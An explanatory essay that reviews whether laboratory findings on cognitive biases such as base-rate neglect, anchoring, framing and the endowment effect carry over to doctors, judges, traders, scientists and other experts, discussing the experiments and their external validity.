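# Do laboratory findings on cognitive bias apply to experts, markets and high-stakes decisions?

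## Stating the claim: what a laboratory bias is and what has to carry over

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgments or choices from a stated standard, such as probability theory or what later turned out to be true. If nearly everyone in a group guesses too high, the group has a bias, and asking more people does not correct it. Errors are noise when half the group guesses too high and half too low, and the average may then still be close to right.

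Much of the research goes back to *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), in which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman surveyed their own and others' experiments. They argued that people judge uncertain things with a few heuristics, or rules of thumb, which usually serve them well but sometimes lead to severe errors in a predictable direction. The economist Conlisk, in *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996), cited a "mountain of experiments" in which people see patterns in random data, ignore relevant information and are more confident than their evidence allows. Writers on medicine, finance and government now use the names of these biases to describe doctors, traders and ministers, but most of the people tested were students or, later, online volunteers. Whether the findings carry over depends on what the experimenters found and on what a writer claims about the target group, meaning the people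 the claim describes rather than those in the experiment.

A bias is a departure from a standard, and researchers use two standards. Coherence requires a person's judgments to fit together according to logic and probability theory, whatever the facts are. Correspondence requires the judgments to match the facts. Someone who every morning gives rain in the Sahara a 90% chance, and a dry day 10%, is coherent because the two probabilities add up to 100%, but fails on correspondence because it rarely rains there.

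For probabilities, the usual test of correspondence is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. In one study that Tversky and Kahneman describe, people considered 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, and named values that they thought the truth had only a 10% chance of lying beyond. The truth lay beyond those values 24% of the time, so people were overconfident. A second group saw the same values and stated the odds themselves. This group was too cautious, and events to which it gave an average probability of 34% happened 26% of the time. The direction of the error therefore depended on how the question was asked, even for the same quantities.

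### Four classic tasks

Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to how common something is when judging a particular case. In the experiment that made it famous, people read short personality sketches and estimated the chance that each described an engineer rather than a lawyer. One group was told that the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other that the pool was 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the odds on "engineer" for any given sketch should be (0.7/0.3)², or 5.44, times as high in the first group as in the second. The two groups gave essentially the same answers. Even when a sketch gave no clue to the man's profession, both groups put the chance that he was an engineer at one half. They used the proportions correctly when they had no sketch to read.

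In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues gave students in Nairobi the medical version of the problem to see whether very large rewards would improve their answers. In this version, 1% of women who go for screening at age 40 have breast cancer. A woman with cancer has an 80% chance of a positive mammogram, and a woman without it has a 9.6% chance. If a 40-year-old woman has a positive result in routine screening, how likely is it that she has cancer?

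Take 1,000 such women. Ten have cancer, and eight of those ten test positive. The other 990 do not have it, but 9.6% of them, about 95, test positive as well. That makes about 103 positive results, of which eight come from women with cancer. As a formula:

P(cancer given a positive result) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.10304 ≈ 7.8%

People's answers are consistently too high. A positive result feels like strong evidence because the test catches 80% of cancers, and it does raise the probability of cancer from 1% to nearly 8%. The probability stays low because healthy women are so numerous that their false positives outnumber the true positives by about twelve to one. Someone who ignored the base rate, and treated cancer and no cancer as equally likely before the test, would answer 89%.

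Anchoring is the pull of a previously seen number on a later estimate. Tversky and Kahneman describe people who watched a wheel of fortune stop at an arbitrary number, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people whose wheel stopped at 10, and 45 among those whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce this difference.

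A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same options differently, for example as gains or as losses. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine a disease that threatened to kill 600 Americans. One group of 152 students chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving none. The certain programme was chosen by 72% of them. Another 155 students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths: 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, 22% chose the certain programme. A reasonable person may prefer either programme, so the standard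 is whether the choices are coherent. If 200 survivors out of 600 is the same outcome as 400 deaths, a preference should not change with the wording.

The sunk-cost effect is continuing a course of action because of what one has already spent on it. The economist Richard Thaler tells the standard story in a piece for Chicago Booth. He and a friend had free tickets to a basketball game, normally a 75-minute drive away, but stayed home because of a snowstorm. The friend said they would have gone if they had paid for the tickets, even though the money would have been gone either way and the storm would have been just as bad. This is only an anecdote, whereas an experiment would tell some people that the tickets were a gift and others that they had cost full price, then compare how many in each group would go.

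### From an average effect to other people

Each student in the disease experiment read only one version of the problem, so the evidence for a bias comes from comparing the two groups, not from any student contradicting themselves. When chance alone decides who reads which version, the groups are alike on average in age, ability, mood and everything else, so the experimenter can attribute a sizeable difference in their answers to the wording. That difference is the average effect, which for the disease problem is 72 minus 22, or 50 percentage points.

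An average of this kind gives only a rough idea of how many individuals would choose differently when the wording changes. If the two groups of students were alike, between 50% and 72% of such students would have chosen the certain programme in the first wording and the gamble in the second. The other 28% to 50% would not have switched in that direction. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that the pattern of preferences behind the effect is common but not universal.

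It is even weaker evidence about people who were not in the study. Random assignment gives a study internal validity, which means we can conclude that the change in wording caused the change in choices among these participants. It does not provide external validity, the degree to which a result holds for people, tasks and settings other than those studied. A result may not carry over because of a moderator, a feature of the people or the setting that makes an effect larger or smaller. Suppose that a framing effect is 50 points among people new to such problems and 10 points among people who meet them at work. A sample with nine newcomers in every ten people will show an average effect of 46 points, while a profession with one newcomer in ten will show 14. Both averages are correct, but each applies only to groups with that mix of newcomers and experienced people.

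A target group of professionals can differ from a classroom of students in many ways. The professionals are usually older and have been selected by years of examinations and promotions. They may have made the judgment in question thousands of times, with or without learning the outcomes. Their mistakes may end a career or kill a patient. They may work in an institution that gives every scan to a second reader, or in a market where someone profits by trading against their errors. They may also come from a culture far from the Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies that supply most study participants. The material that people work on can differ too. *Adapt the Object to the Subject* (2026), a paper on experiments in software engineering, notes that researchers in that field associate external validity mostly with the participants and less often discuss the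 objects they worked on. Any of these differences may be a moderator, and it is not obvious in advance whether it would strengthen or weaken a bias. For example, long practice could teach a doctor the base rate, or it could only increase the doctor's confidence in a wrong answer.

### Three claims of rising strength

"Doctors neglect base rates" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

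The weakest claim is that the group shows the bias on average. For example, doctors who see a positive mammogram put the probability of cancer, on average, above 7.8%. An experiment on doctors can test this.

A stronger claim is that the bias is large enough to change decisions. This depends on the threshold for acting. If a doctor orders a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer exceeds 5%, the correct answer of 7.8% and a mistaken estimate of 80% both lead to a biopsy, so the error doesn't change that decision. If the threshold is 20%, the same error sends a woman for a biopsy that the doctor's own rule would have spared her. Because a small error can cross a threshold and a large one may not, measuring the judgment alone can't show whether a bias is harmful.

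The strongest claim is that the bias explains a particular decision or disagreement, for example, that a doctor ordered a biopsy because of base-rate neglect. The doctor may instead have been following a hospital protocol, fearing a lawsuit or respecting the patient's wishes. Even a proven average effect in the right population doesn't establish why a particular person made a choice. In the disease experiment, 72% chose the certain programme when they read about lives saved, and 22% chose it under the other wording. Even with an effect this large, 22 of every 72 people who chose the certain programme would have chosen it anyway, assuming that the wording pushes nobody the opposite way. If the figures were 60% and 50%, five out of six would have chosen it anyway, and framing would be a poor guess at why any one of them did. Disagreements are even harder to explain, because a bias that two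 experts share to the same degree cannot account for their difference. One needs evidence that it moved one of them more than the other, or moved them in different directions.

### The opening positions

Tversky and Kahneman thought their findings applied beyond students. They wrote that experienced researchers are prone to the same biases "when they think intuitively", and that qualification is part of the claim. They held that people with statistical training avoid elementary errors but slip in more intricate problems, where the right method is less obvious. Their evidence included a study of research psychologists who put far too much trust in small samples. In 1981 they added that they had seen the disease-problem reversal among university faculty and physicians, though in a single sentence without figures. Cosmos' *Even scientists jump to conclusions and that's a problem* later reported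 that when an investigator named Dingledine gave classic tasks to faculty members and postdocs, more than half wrongly thought that some exact sequences of eight births were likelier than others. This result supports presence, the weakest claim, on a puzzle outside their daily work.

Many economists dismissed the experimental findings. One of their replies, which Thaler (1986) discussed in *The Psychology and Economics Conference Handbook*, was that people will get it right if the stakes are large enough. Thaler answered that this was an empirical question. He went through the objections at greater length in *Behavioral Economics* (Thaler, 2016), his presidential address to the American Economic Association. Milton Friedman had argued that an expert billiard player shoots as if he knew the mathematics of the table, since otherwise he would not be an expert. Others replied that individual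 errors cancel out, that people learn when they can repeat a task, or that markets discipline those who fail to learn.

Systematic errors do not cancel, so that objection fails wherever a bias is real. On markets, Thaler replied that firms usually earn more by catering to their customers' mistakes than by correcting them. His best-known answer is that people have fewer chances to learn when the stakes are high, because larger decisions come up less often. People buy milk every week and choose a career perhaps once. This argument is persuasive about households but much less so about professionals, some of whom make grave decisions daily. A radiologist reads thousands of scans, although a minister may face only one epidemic in a lifetime. Thaler also conceded that a model of optimal behaviour may describe experts well in many activities.

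Economists and psychologists disagreed partly over what counts as a fair test. Hertwig and Ortmann (2001) contrast the practice of psychologists with that of experimental economists, who give participants a precise script, repeat the trials, pay for performance and forbid deception. Conlisk reviewed both literatures and concluded that incentives, expertise and chances to learn do weaken biases, but typically only to a limited extent. He also cited the experimental economist Vernon Smith's view that repeated market transactions with real money can weaken them much more.

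Another criticism is about the laboratory tasks themselves. Baigelenov, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Are Cognitive Biases as Important as they Seem for Data Visualization?*, draw on naturalistic decision making, the study of how people decide in real working conditions, and on the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's idea of ecological rationality, which holds that whether a rule of thumb is good depends on the environment. Expert work often involves many unknowns and no agreed formula, conditions that are hard to recreate in a laboratory. So an apparent error may show only that the experimenter chose the wrong standard. In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, Gigerenzer goes further and disputes the assumptions that biases show a lack of rationality, that education can hardly correct them, and that they cause substantial harm.

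The mammography problem shows how much this matters. If a doctor sees only women referred by other doctors, and 10% of them have cancer, the correct answer after a positive result on the same test rises from 7.8% to about 48%. A doctor who says "about half" from habit is then nearly right about these patients, though badly wrong about the woman in the puzzle. A critic needs to know the base rate among the doctor's own patients before calling the doctor biased at work. Responses to the disease problem are harder to excuse this way, because 400 deaths among 600 people is the same outcome as 200 survivors, whether the reader is in a ministry or a classroom. The excuse could still hold if readers take the wording as a hint about something left unsaid.

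## Looking at experiments on the professionals themselves

Before arguing about whether doctors or judges would be expected to differ from students, it helps to check whether researchers have already tested them. Researchers have run such experiments on more professions than the usual complaint about student samples suggests.

*On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (McNeil and colleagues, 1982) reports an early experiment in which 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with various chronic illnesses imagined that they had lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. Some read the outcomes as numbers of survivors. Of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the treatment period, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years. Of 100 who have radiation, all live through the treatment, 77 are alive after a year and 22 after five. Others read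 the same outcomes as numbers of deaths. Surgery has the better five-year survival rate but carries a 10% risk of dying during the treatment period, and that risk seems larger when it is described as ten deaths than as 90 survivors.

Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, report that 18% of respondents chose radiation over surgery when outcomes were described in terms of survival, and 44% did when they were described in terms of mortality. They also report that the effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients. According to the Statistics.com page *puzzle surgery or radiation*, which retells the experiment from Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, 84% of physicians chose surgery under the survival wording and 50% under the mortality wording.

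The patients and students are as important in this experiment as the physicians, because without them it would show that wording influences doctors but not whether medical training offers any protection. Many studies of professionals have no such comparison group, so they can't support the common claim that experts are "just as biased as everyone else".

It also matters whether the task is one the expert does at work. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, define expertise as knowledge of a particular domain, and superior performance in one domain transfers little to others. After a glance at a chessboard, masters recall the position better than novices if it could come from a real game, but no better if the pieces are placed at random. The lung cancer question is medical, but physicians answer it as if they were the patient, whereas at work they recommend treatment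 to someone else. The result therefore shows that wording affects physicians' own preferences, but it doesn't show how much wording affects their recommendations.

Doctors can do much better than lay people on a question they face every day. In *Comparison of the accuracy of residents, senior physicians and surrogate decision-makers*, intensive-care doctors and the surrogates deciding on patients' behalf predicted who would die in hospital. They estimated either the chance of surviving or the chance of dying. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk of death than a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing earns 0.5. Senior physicians scored 0.85 on the survival question and 0.79 on the death question. Surrogates scored 0.69 and 0.56, and the second figure is not reliably better than guessing. The doctors' advantage is more impressive because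 these were real patients. But the score only measures how well people rank patients. A doctor who doubled every estimated risk of death under one wording would keep the same score, so the wording could still have affected the probabilities.

### Doctors and base rates

Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 American primary-care practitioners, about half of them doctors still in residency training. The practitioners read descriptions of routine cases and estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. For a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms of breast cancer and no special risk factors, their median estimate of the probability that she had the disease after a positive mammogram was 50%, whereas the evidence supports 3% to 9%.

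The estimates made before testing suggest that these errors came largely from starting with too high a probability, rather than from neglecting the base rate as in the classic puzzle. In another of the cases, a 65-year-old man had foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty in urinating. His chance of a urinary tract infection was at most 1%. A positive culture multiplies the odds of infection by nine, so odds of 1 to 99 become 9 to 99, a probability of 8.3%. The practitioners' median multiplier was also nine. But their median estimate before the test was 20%, and multiplying those odds of 1 to 4 by nine gives 9 to 4, or 69%. Their median estimate after a positive result was higher still, at 80%.

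So these practitioners used a base rate that was far too high, rather than ignoring it. With the exercise stress test for heart disease, they also treated a positive result as multiplying the odds of disease by 21, when the evidence supports a figure between 2 and 3.

Respondents showed base-rate neglect in the strict sense on a hypothetical question that supplied all the numbers. A disease affects one person in 1,000, the test catches every case, and 5% of healthy people test positive. By the same arithmetic as in the mammography puzzle, a person who tests positive has about a 2% chance of having the disease, but the median answer was 95%. A doctor who ignores prevalence needs to learn how to use it, whereas one who has the wrong prevalence needs better figures.

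Completing residency made little difference. Residents put the chance of cancer after the positive mammogram at 60%, and attending physicians put it at 50%. The survey is also relevant to the stronger claim that the bias changes decisions, because 71% of the practitioners said they would give antibiotics to the man with the positive culture. However, Morgan and colleagues did not observe actual treatment decisions, and they had no lay comparison group.

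Other studies have found similar errors. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, 414 family doctors in Istanbul overestimated the probability of disease in all six cases they considered. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* (2026) reports that many surgeons neglected base rates, though to varying degrees. At least in primary care, the claim that doctors overestimate the probability of common diseases in written cases is well supported.

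### Judges

In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), the legal scholars Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich tested 167 federal magistrate judges for five biases and found all five. The judges did somewhat better than lay people on two of them, framing and the inverse fallacy. The inverse fallacy is confusing the chance of the evidence if a hypothesis is true with the chance that the hypothesis is true given the evidence.

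The same three authors describe the second task in *Blinking on the Bench* (2007). A barrel falls from a warehouse and injures a passer-by. Workers secure barrels negligently once in 1,000 times. A negligently secured barrel breaks loose 90% of the time and a safely secured one 1% of the time, so the chance that negligence caused the accident is only 8.3%. About 40% of the judges chose the right range, 0–25%, and about 40% chose 76–100%. Guthrie and colleagues thought the judges had done admirably, because fewer than 20% of doctors had solved a nearly identical medical problem. The comparison seems unfairly favourable to the judges, because they picked one of four ranges and had a 25% chance of guessing correctly, whereas the doctors had to come up with a number.

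Judges fared worse with anchors. Guthrie and colleagues describe an experiment in which judges decided how much to award a schoolteacher who lost his right arm after a delivery truck sideswiped him. One group of 37 judges learned that he wanted "a significant monetary payment". Another 38 learned that his lawyer had demanded $10 million at a settlement conference, a figure they knew they should ignore. The mean award was $808,000 in the first group and $2.21 million in the second. The medians were closer, at $700,000 and $1 million, so a minority of very large awards explains much of the gap between the means. Low anchors also reduce awards. When judges first had to rule on a hopeless motion claiming that a similar case was worth less than $75,000, their mean award was $882,000, against $1,249,000 among judges who saw no motion.

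Prison sentences shift in the same way. Berthet (2022), in *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making*, cites an experiment in which criminal trial judges gave an average sentence of 24.4 months when the prosecutor asked for 34, and 17.6 months for the same crime when the prosecutor asked for 12. A judge could defend this difference, since a prosecutor's request may reflect how serious the case is.

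Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, answered that defence by making the number plainly meaningless. In one of their studies, legal professionals set the prosecutor's demand themselves by throwing a pair of dice, which the experimenters had loaded to total three or nine. Those who threw nine gave sentences of about eight months on average, and those who threw three gave about five. Englich and colleagues found that neither expertise nor experience reduced the effect.

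Wider evidence supports anchoring in legal decisions, though not the dice result in particular. Bystranowski et al. (2021) pooled the legal experiments in a meta-analysis and concluded that salient numbers affect damages and prison terms, perhaps more in some conditions than others. For people in general, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports an average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, which remains large after a correction for unpublished results. The effect is smaller or absent when a number only appears in passing. It is therefore reasonable to claim that a number judges have to consider can influence their awards, but not that any number in the file will.

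Experiments on hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were, gave less consistent results. Guthrie and colleagues described a prisoner's lawsuit to judges, told different groups different outcomes of the appeal, and asked which of three outcomes had been the most likely. If hearing an outcome had no influence, the shares of each group choosing the one they had heard would add up to 100%, but they added up to 172%. In another experiment, the judges showed no clear hindsight bias. Some had to decide whether a police officer had enough evidence for a warrant to search a car. Others had to decide whether to admit evidence from a search without a warrant, knowing that the officer had found drugs and a murder weapon. The officer won the support of 23.9% of the judges deciding on the warrant and 27.7% of those who knew what the search had found, a difference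 that chance could easily produce. Guthrie and colleagues suggest that the intricate law on searches prompts judges to think carefully. That is a guess made after the fact, but because the two results differ, any claim that a profession has a bias should name the task.

### When amateurs take the same test

In Northcraft and Neale's *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), estate agents and business students visited a real house, read a packet of information about it and estimated its value. The packets were the same except for the listing price. For every $10,000 added to that price, the agents' valuations rose by about $4,100 and the students' by about $4,800. The students conceded that the listing price had influenced them, while the agents denied it. A listing price carries some information about a house, so not all of its influence is necessarily an error. But the influence is hard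 to excuse in agents who value houses for a living and believed they had set the price aside.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman found order and framing effects even in philosophers, who spend their careers looking for inconsistencies in arguments. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), more than 300 philosophers judged moral dilemmas in different orders. The order changed their verdicts about as much as it changed those of other academics and the public, and it also affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards. In a second experiment, published in 2015, philosophers showed framing effects on a version of the disease problem that were no smaller than those of other academics. Asking them to pause and consider other ways of describing the case didn't reduce the effects, and neither did specialist knowledge of the issue or a stable opinion formed beforehand.

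In *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?* (2005), Haigh and List found that professional traders showed more of this bias than students. They gave 54 traders from the Chicago Board of Trade and 64 students 100 units of money in each of nine rounds. Players could stake any part of it on a gamble, with a one-in-three chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a two-in-three chance of losing it. Some players chose a stake and saw the result every round. Others fixed their stake for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result. A single round loses money two times in three, but three rounds at the same stake lose money only if all three fail, which happens 30% of the time. Someone who hates losses will therefore stake less on the same gamble if they see every result. The students staked roughly 51 units when they saw each round and 62 when they saw three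 together, while the traders staked roughly 45 and 75. The difference was about 11 units for students and 30 for traders, the reverse of what we would expect if expertise reduced the bias, though this is one modest sample playing an artificial game.

Senior executives are also overconfident in their forecasts. Berthet describes 40 quarterly surveys in which finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, forecast the return of the American stock market and gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing it. For one-year returns, the range contained the actual return 36% of the time. Even in the calmest quarters it did so only 59% of the time, so the market crash of 2008 can't fully explain the errors. The forecasts were about real events, so critics can't object that the scenario was invented. The surveys covered only executives, so they don't show whether ordinary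 people would have given wider ranges.

Berthet also reports a more encouraging result from a strategy exercise. Management students read about a company's options in terms of either gains or losses, and 45.5% of those who read about gains chose the cautious option, compared with 9% of those who read about losses. This difference vanished among students who first drew a diagram of the factors involved and how they affected one another. Senior managers at a bank also showed a large difference, which vanished among those who drew the diagram first.

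### Scientists judging their own field

Of the professionals studied in this literature, scientists are the most similar to AI researchers, because their job is to work with evidence. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, reanalysed five studies in which 640 behavioural scientists predicted the results of experiments in their own field. Their predictions were consistently too high. Practitioners predicted that the average nudge in a gym experiment would add 2.5 visits a week, but it added about one visit every six weeks. For 126 trials run by two American "nudge units" (teams that test small changes to public services and messages), forecasters predicted an average gain of 5.0 percentage points, but the actual gain was 1.6. Psychologists gave the average published psychology finding a 54% chance of holding up when other researchers repeated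 the experiment, but the estimate based on the results was 32%.

Bowen also compared the scientists with crude rules. For the psychology findings he used the Brier score, the mean squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, where lower is better. The psychologists scored 0.31, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every study a 50% chance. In the gym study, the nudge trials and a study of text messages about flu vaccination, the scientists predicted less accurately than a rule that always predicted no effect.

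Losing to that rule is less damning than it sounds, because the scientists lost mainly through disagreement with one another. The flu messages raised vaccination by 2.1 people per hundred and the scientists predicted 4.5 on average, so their average forecast missed by about as much as a forecast of zero. Their mean squared error was 64, and a uniform overestimate of 2.4 would account for only about 6 of that, so most of their error was noise.

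Experience with nudge trials may have helped a little. Forecasters who had run more than five trials overestimated the gains by 2.2 points, less than the novices did, but the differences between the groups could have been chance. Bowen leaves open whether most people would also overrate such treatments. His results are a good reason to ask whether AI researchers overrate what works in their own field, but they can't answer that question.

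Training can also shape what a scientist sees. Whitehead and Curtis (2022), in *Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts*, describe a study in which 412 geoscientists, from master's students to people with more than 15 years' experience, interpreted a seismic image, a picture of buried rock layers. The researchers had generated the image from a model, so they knew the right answer. Only 21% identified the correct geological setting, and the answers tended to follow the person's speciality. For example, a student of salt formations found a body of salt, while a veteran of thrust faults found only a thrust fault. Whitehead and Curtis point out, however, that participants had to give a single interpretation, could not state their confidence in it, and lacked the background information geologists normally have.

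### What a written case can show

The same objection applies to much of the evidence on doctors and judges. Berthet reviewed 79 publications on management, finance, medicine and law and concluded that about a dozen biases affect professionals' decisions in these fields, most often overconfidence. The quality of the evidence varies considerably. Much of the work on business strategy consists of anecdotes about failed decisions. Finance researchers have real trading records, but most of their research concerns private investors, and the few findings on institutional investors suggest that they have the same biases to a lesser extent. In medicine and law, researchers rely mainly on vignettes, which are short written cases that participants read and decide.

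An earlier review that Berthet cites covered 213 studies of medical decisions. Of these, 77% used hypothetical vignettes and only 34% tested medical personnel, so a claim about bias in medical decisions may rest largely on studies of patients or the public. Of 72 studies on framing, 28 found the effect, 28 found it only in some of the people tested, and 16 did not find it. Doctors and others responded more consistently to how a treatment's benefit was expressed. In 25 of 29 studies, participants favoured a treatment more when they read the relative reduction in risk (say, "halves the risk") than the absolute figures.

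Berthet warns that a significant difference between two groups of judges reading an invented case does not prove that the same thing happens in court. A real judge hears witnesses and lawyers from both sides, has more than a few minutes, and may have to give reasons that a higher court will read. This suggests that vignettes exaggerate bias. Vignettes can also make experts look worse by leaving out information they are good at using. In an experiment that Larrick and Feiler describe, doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, from written lists of the visible signs, or from a list followed by the photograph. Residents did better when they read the list before seeing the photograph, but dermatologists and family practitioners did worse with the list, apparently because it interfered with their habit of looking for the signs that mattered.

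Studying professionals at work is not necessarily better than studying people in a laboratory. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a review of research on emergency teams, includes a study that found examples of framing in five of ten interviews. Someone had to judge what counted as an example, and that judgment could itself be biased. Berthet cites an experiment in which 37 physicians read eight cases and looked for biases in them. They identified an average of 3.45 biases per case when the outcome implied a wrong diagnosis and 1.75 when it implied a right one.

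A vignette may also understate a problem. In a 1975 study that Berthet describes, judges setting bail in fictitious cases considered the defendant's criminal record and other relevant facts. In court, the same judges relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. That may have been sensible if the prosecutors had already weighed the same facts, but the fictitious cases still gave the wrong idea of how these judges set bail.

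## Judging whether practice and feedback have removed the bias

Professionals who show a bias on an unfamiliar written case may still have lost it in the work they repeat every day. How likely that is depends on the work. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out two conditions under which people develop trustworthy intuitions. Gary Klein, a psychologist, had studied how fire commanders make good decisions under time pressure, and he and Kahneman were surprised by how much they agreed.

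One condition for real skill is a regular environment, where particular outcomes reliably follow signs that a person could learn to recognise. A burning building, for example, probably gives some warning before it collapses. The other is an adequate chance to learn those signs, which requires long practice and quick, unambiguous feedback. Outcomes in a regular environment can still be uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but their skill improves their chances. By contrast, Kahneman and Klein regard the future price of a single share and political events many years ahead as close to unpredictable, so practice can't produce real skill at forecasting them.

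These conditions matter for bias because, in their account, people rely on error-prone rules of thumb when they lack a skilled response to a task.

Quick feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease he was predicting. Estate agents may face a milder version of this problem. If a high listing price raises both an agent's valuation and the buyers' offers, the sale price will seem to confirm the valuation.

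In a 1992 review that Kahneman and Klein describe, the psychologist James Shanteau sorted occupations by how well their experienced members performed. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants, grain inspectors and insurance analysts did well. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts did badly. The occupations with good performance tended to have predictable outcomes, plenty of practice and good feedback. But Shanteau looked for these features after he had sorted the occupations, so the pattern isn't an independent test of the two conditions.

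Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting fraud.

Professionals' confidence is a poor guide to which tasks they have mastered. As an officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

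### Weather forecasters and bridge players

Weather forecasters make similar predictions every day and soon learn whether they were right. Even so, Kahneman and Klein report that forecasters are better at routine forecasts of temperature and rain than at forecasting hail. Forecasters also tend to refuse requests for judgments outside their competence, which Kahneman and Klein associate with jobs that have standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error.

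Bridge should also be a good place to learn about probability, because players get quick feedback. After the bidding, one player, the declarer, has to win a certain number of tricks, and everyone at the table soon finds out whether that happened. Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022), in *Calibration and incentives*, asked 190 amateurs at four tournaments in Warsaw to write down the declarer's chance of success just before play began. When players thought success certain or almost certain, the declarer succeeded only about 75% of the time. When they thought it impossible or very unlikely, the declarer still succeeded about 40% of the time. Their probabilities were too extreme in both directions, and paying for accuracy made no difference. Declarers and their opponents gave similar forecasts, so wishful thinking doesn't explain the errors.

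A likely explanation is that the players had feedback on the outcomes but not on their probability estimates. Krawczyk and Wilamowski note that bridge players rarely make explicit probability forecasts. A player who privately thinks that a contract is 90% safe learns little when it fails once. To discover the error, the player would have to record many such forecasts and count the failures. Bookmakers must put a number on every race and can lose money when it is wrong, so the two conditions suggest that they would be better calibrated, though this is only a prediction.

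Even feedback that people remember correctly may not improve their forecasts. In *Unskilled and optimistic* (2013), competitive bridge players predicted their results before each session and learned the results afterwards. They knew how good they were relative to others and remembered their past results without bias, but their predictions were still overconfident.

### Sports-card traders

Some of the best evidence that experience can reduce a bias comes from economist John List's experiments with sports card traders. He studied the endowment effect, the tendency to demand more to give up a thing than one would pay to acquire it.

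In the basic test for the endowment effect, experimenters give each person item A or item B at random, then let them swap it for the other. Suppose 70% of people prefer A. Without an endowment effect, 30% of those holding A and 70% of those holding B would swap, an average of 50%. The average is 50% however popular A is, so a much lower rate suggests that people favour what they already have. In an early experiment with mugs and chocolate bars, about nine in ten people kept what they had received.

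List found in 2003 that experienced card traders showed no significant endowment effect. But people who never had the bias may be more likely to become traders, which could explain the result even if trading taught them nothing. List (2011), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, addressed this problem by assigning trading experience at random. At a card show near Chicago, he recruited 60 people who made no trades in a typical month. He gave half of them about $25 worth of cards and memorabilia, and a ticket in a $500 lottery for every trade they made over the next six months. At the start, 10% of this group and 13% of the others swapped their item in a test for the effect. In the final test, with new items, 55% of the group encouraged to trade swapped, compared with 21% of the others.

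This is good evidence that the programme changed behaviour, but the size of the change is uncertain. With 29 people left in each group, the gap of about 34 percentage points has a margin of error of roughly 23 points either way. List also acknowledged that people he had rewarded for trading might have thought he wanted them to swap. And his recruits were unusually reluctant to trade at the start. In a similar test using towels and notebooks, part of a German household survey, 32% of respondents swapped (Kübler 2022).

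A brain-imaging study may explain List's result. Asai, Ertac and colleagues (2016), in *Trading experience modulates anterior insula to reduce the endowment effect*, found that experienced traders had less activity in the right anterior insula than novices when selling. UChicago News' *Trading changes how brain processes selling decisions* (2016) describes this area as often associated with pain and negative emotions. Novices showed a similar reduction after being given incentives to trade on eBay for two months.

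In *A Shock Therapy Against the "Endowment Effect"*, Engelmann and Hollard (2009) question what the traders learned. They gave 74 people in Martinique, mostly economics students, three rounds of practice with goods such as coffee and rice. Some could choose whether to trade, while others lost their item unless they exchanged it. In a later test with different goods, 46% of those who had been forced to trade swapped their item, compared with 32% of those who had been free to choose. They suggest that people avoid exchanges because the process seems risky, and so never make the trades that would show them otherwise. A person can therefore spend years in a market without getting this feedback.

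In experiments by Plott and Zeiler, the endowment effect disappeared when the procedure changed. One possible reason is that participants don't want to offend an experimenter by rejecting what looks like a gift. If that explains much of the effect in the laboratory, traders may have had less bias to unlearn.

A much larger study, *Endowment Effects in the Field* (Anagol, Balasubramaniam and Ramadorai, 2017), found that the effect was smaller among experienced investors but did not disappear. It covered 1.5 million Indian investors who had applied for shares in companies joining the stock market. When there were too few shares, a lottery decided who received them. Losers got their money back and could buy the shares once trading began. At the end of the first full month, 62% of winners held the shares, compared with 1% of losers. Among investors who had received shares in more than 30 earlier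 offerings, the figures were 27% and 7%. Experience was not randomly assigned, so the smaller gap could partly reflect the kind of investor who keeps applying. The remaining 20-point gap is still strong evidence against a general claim that experienced investors are free of the effect.
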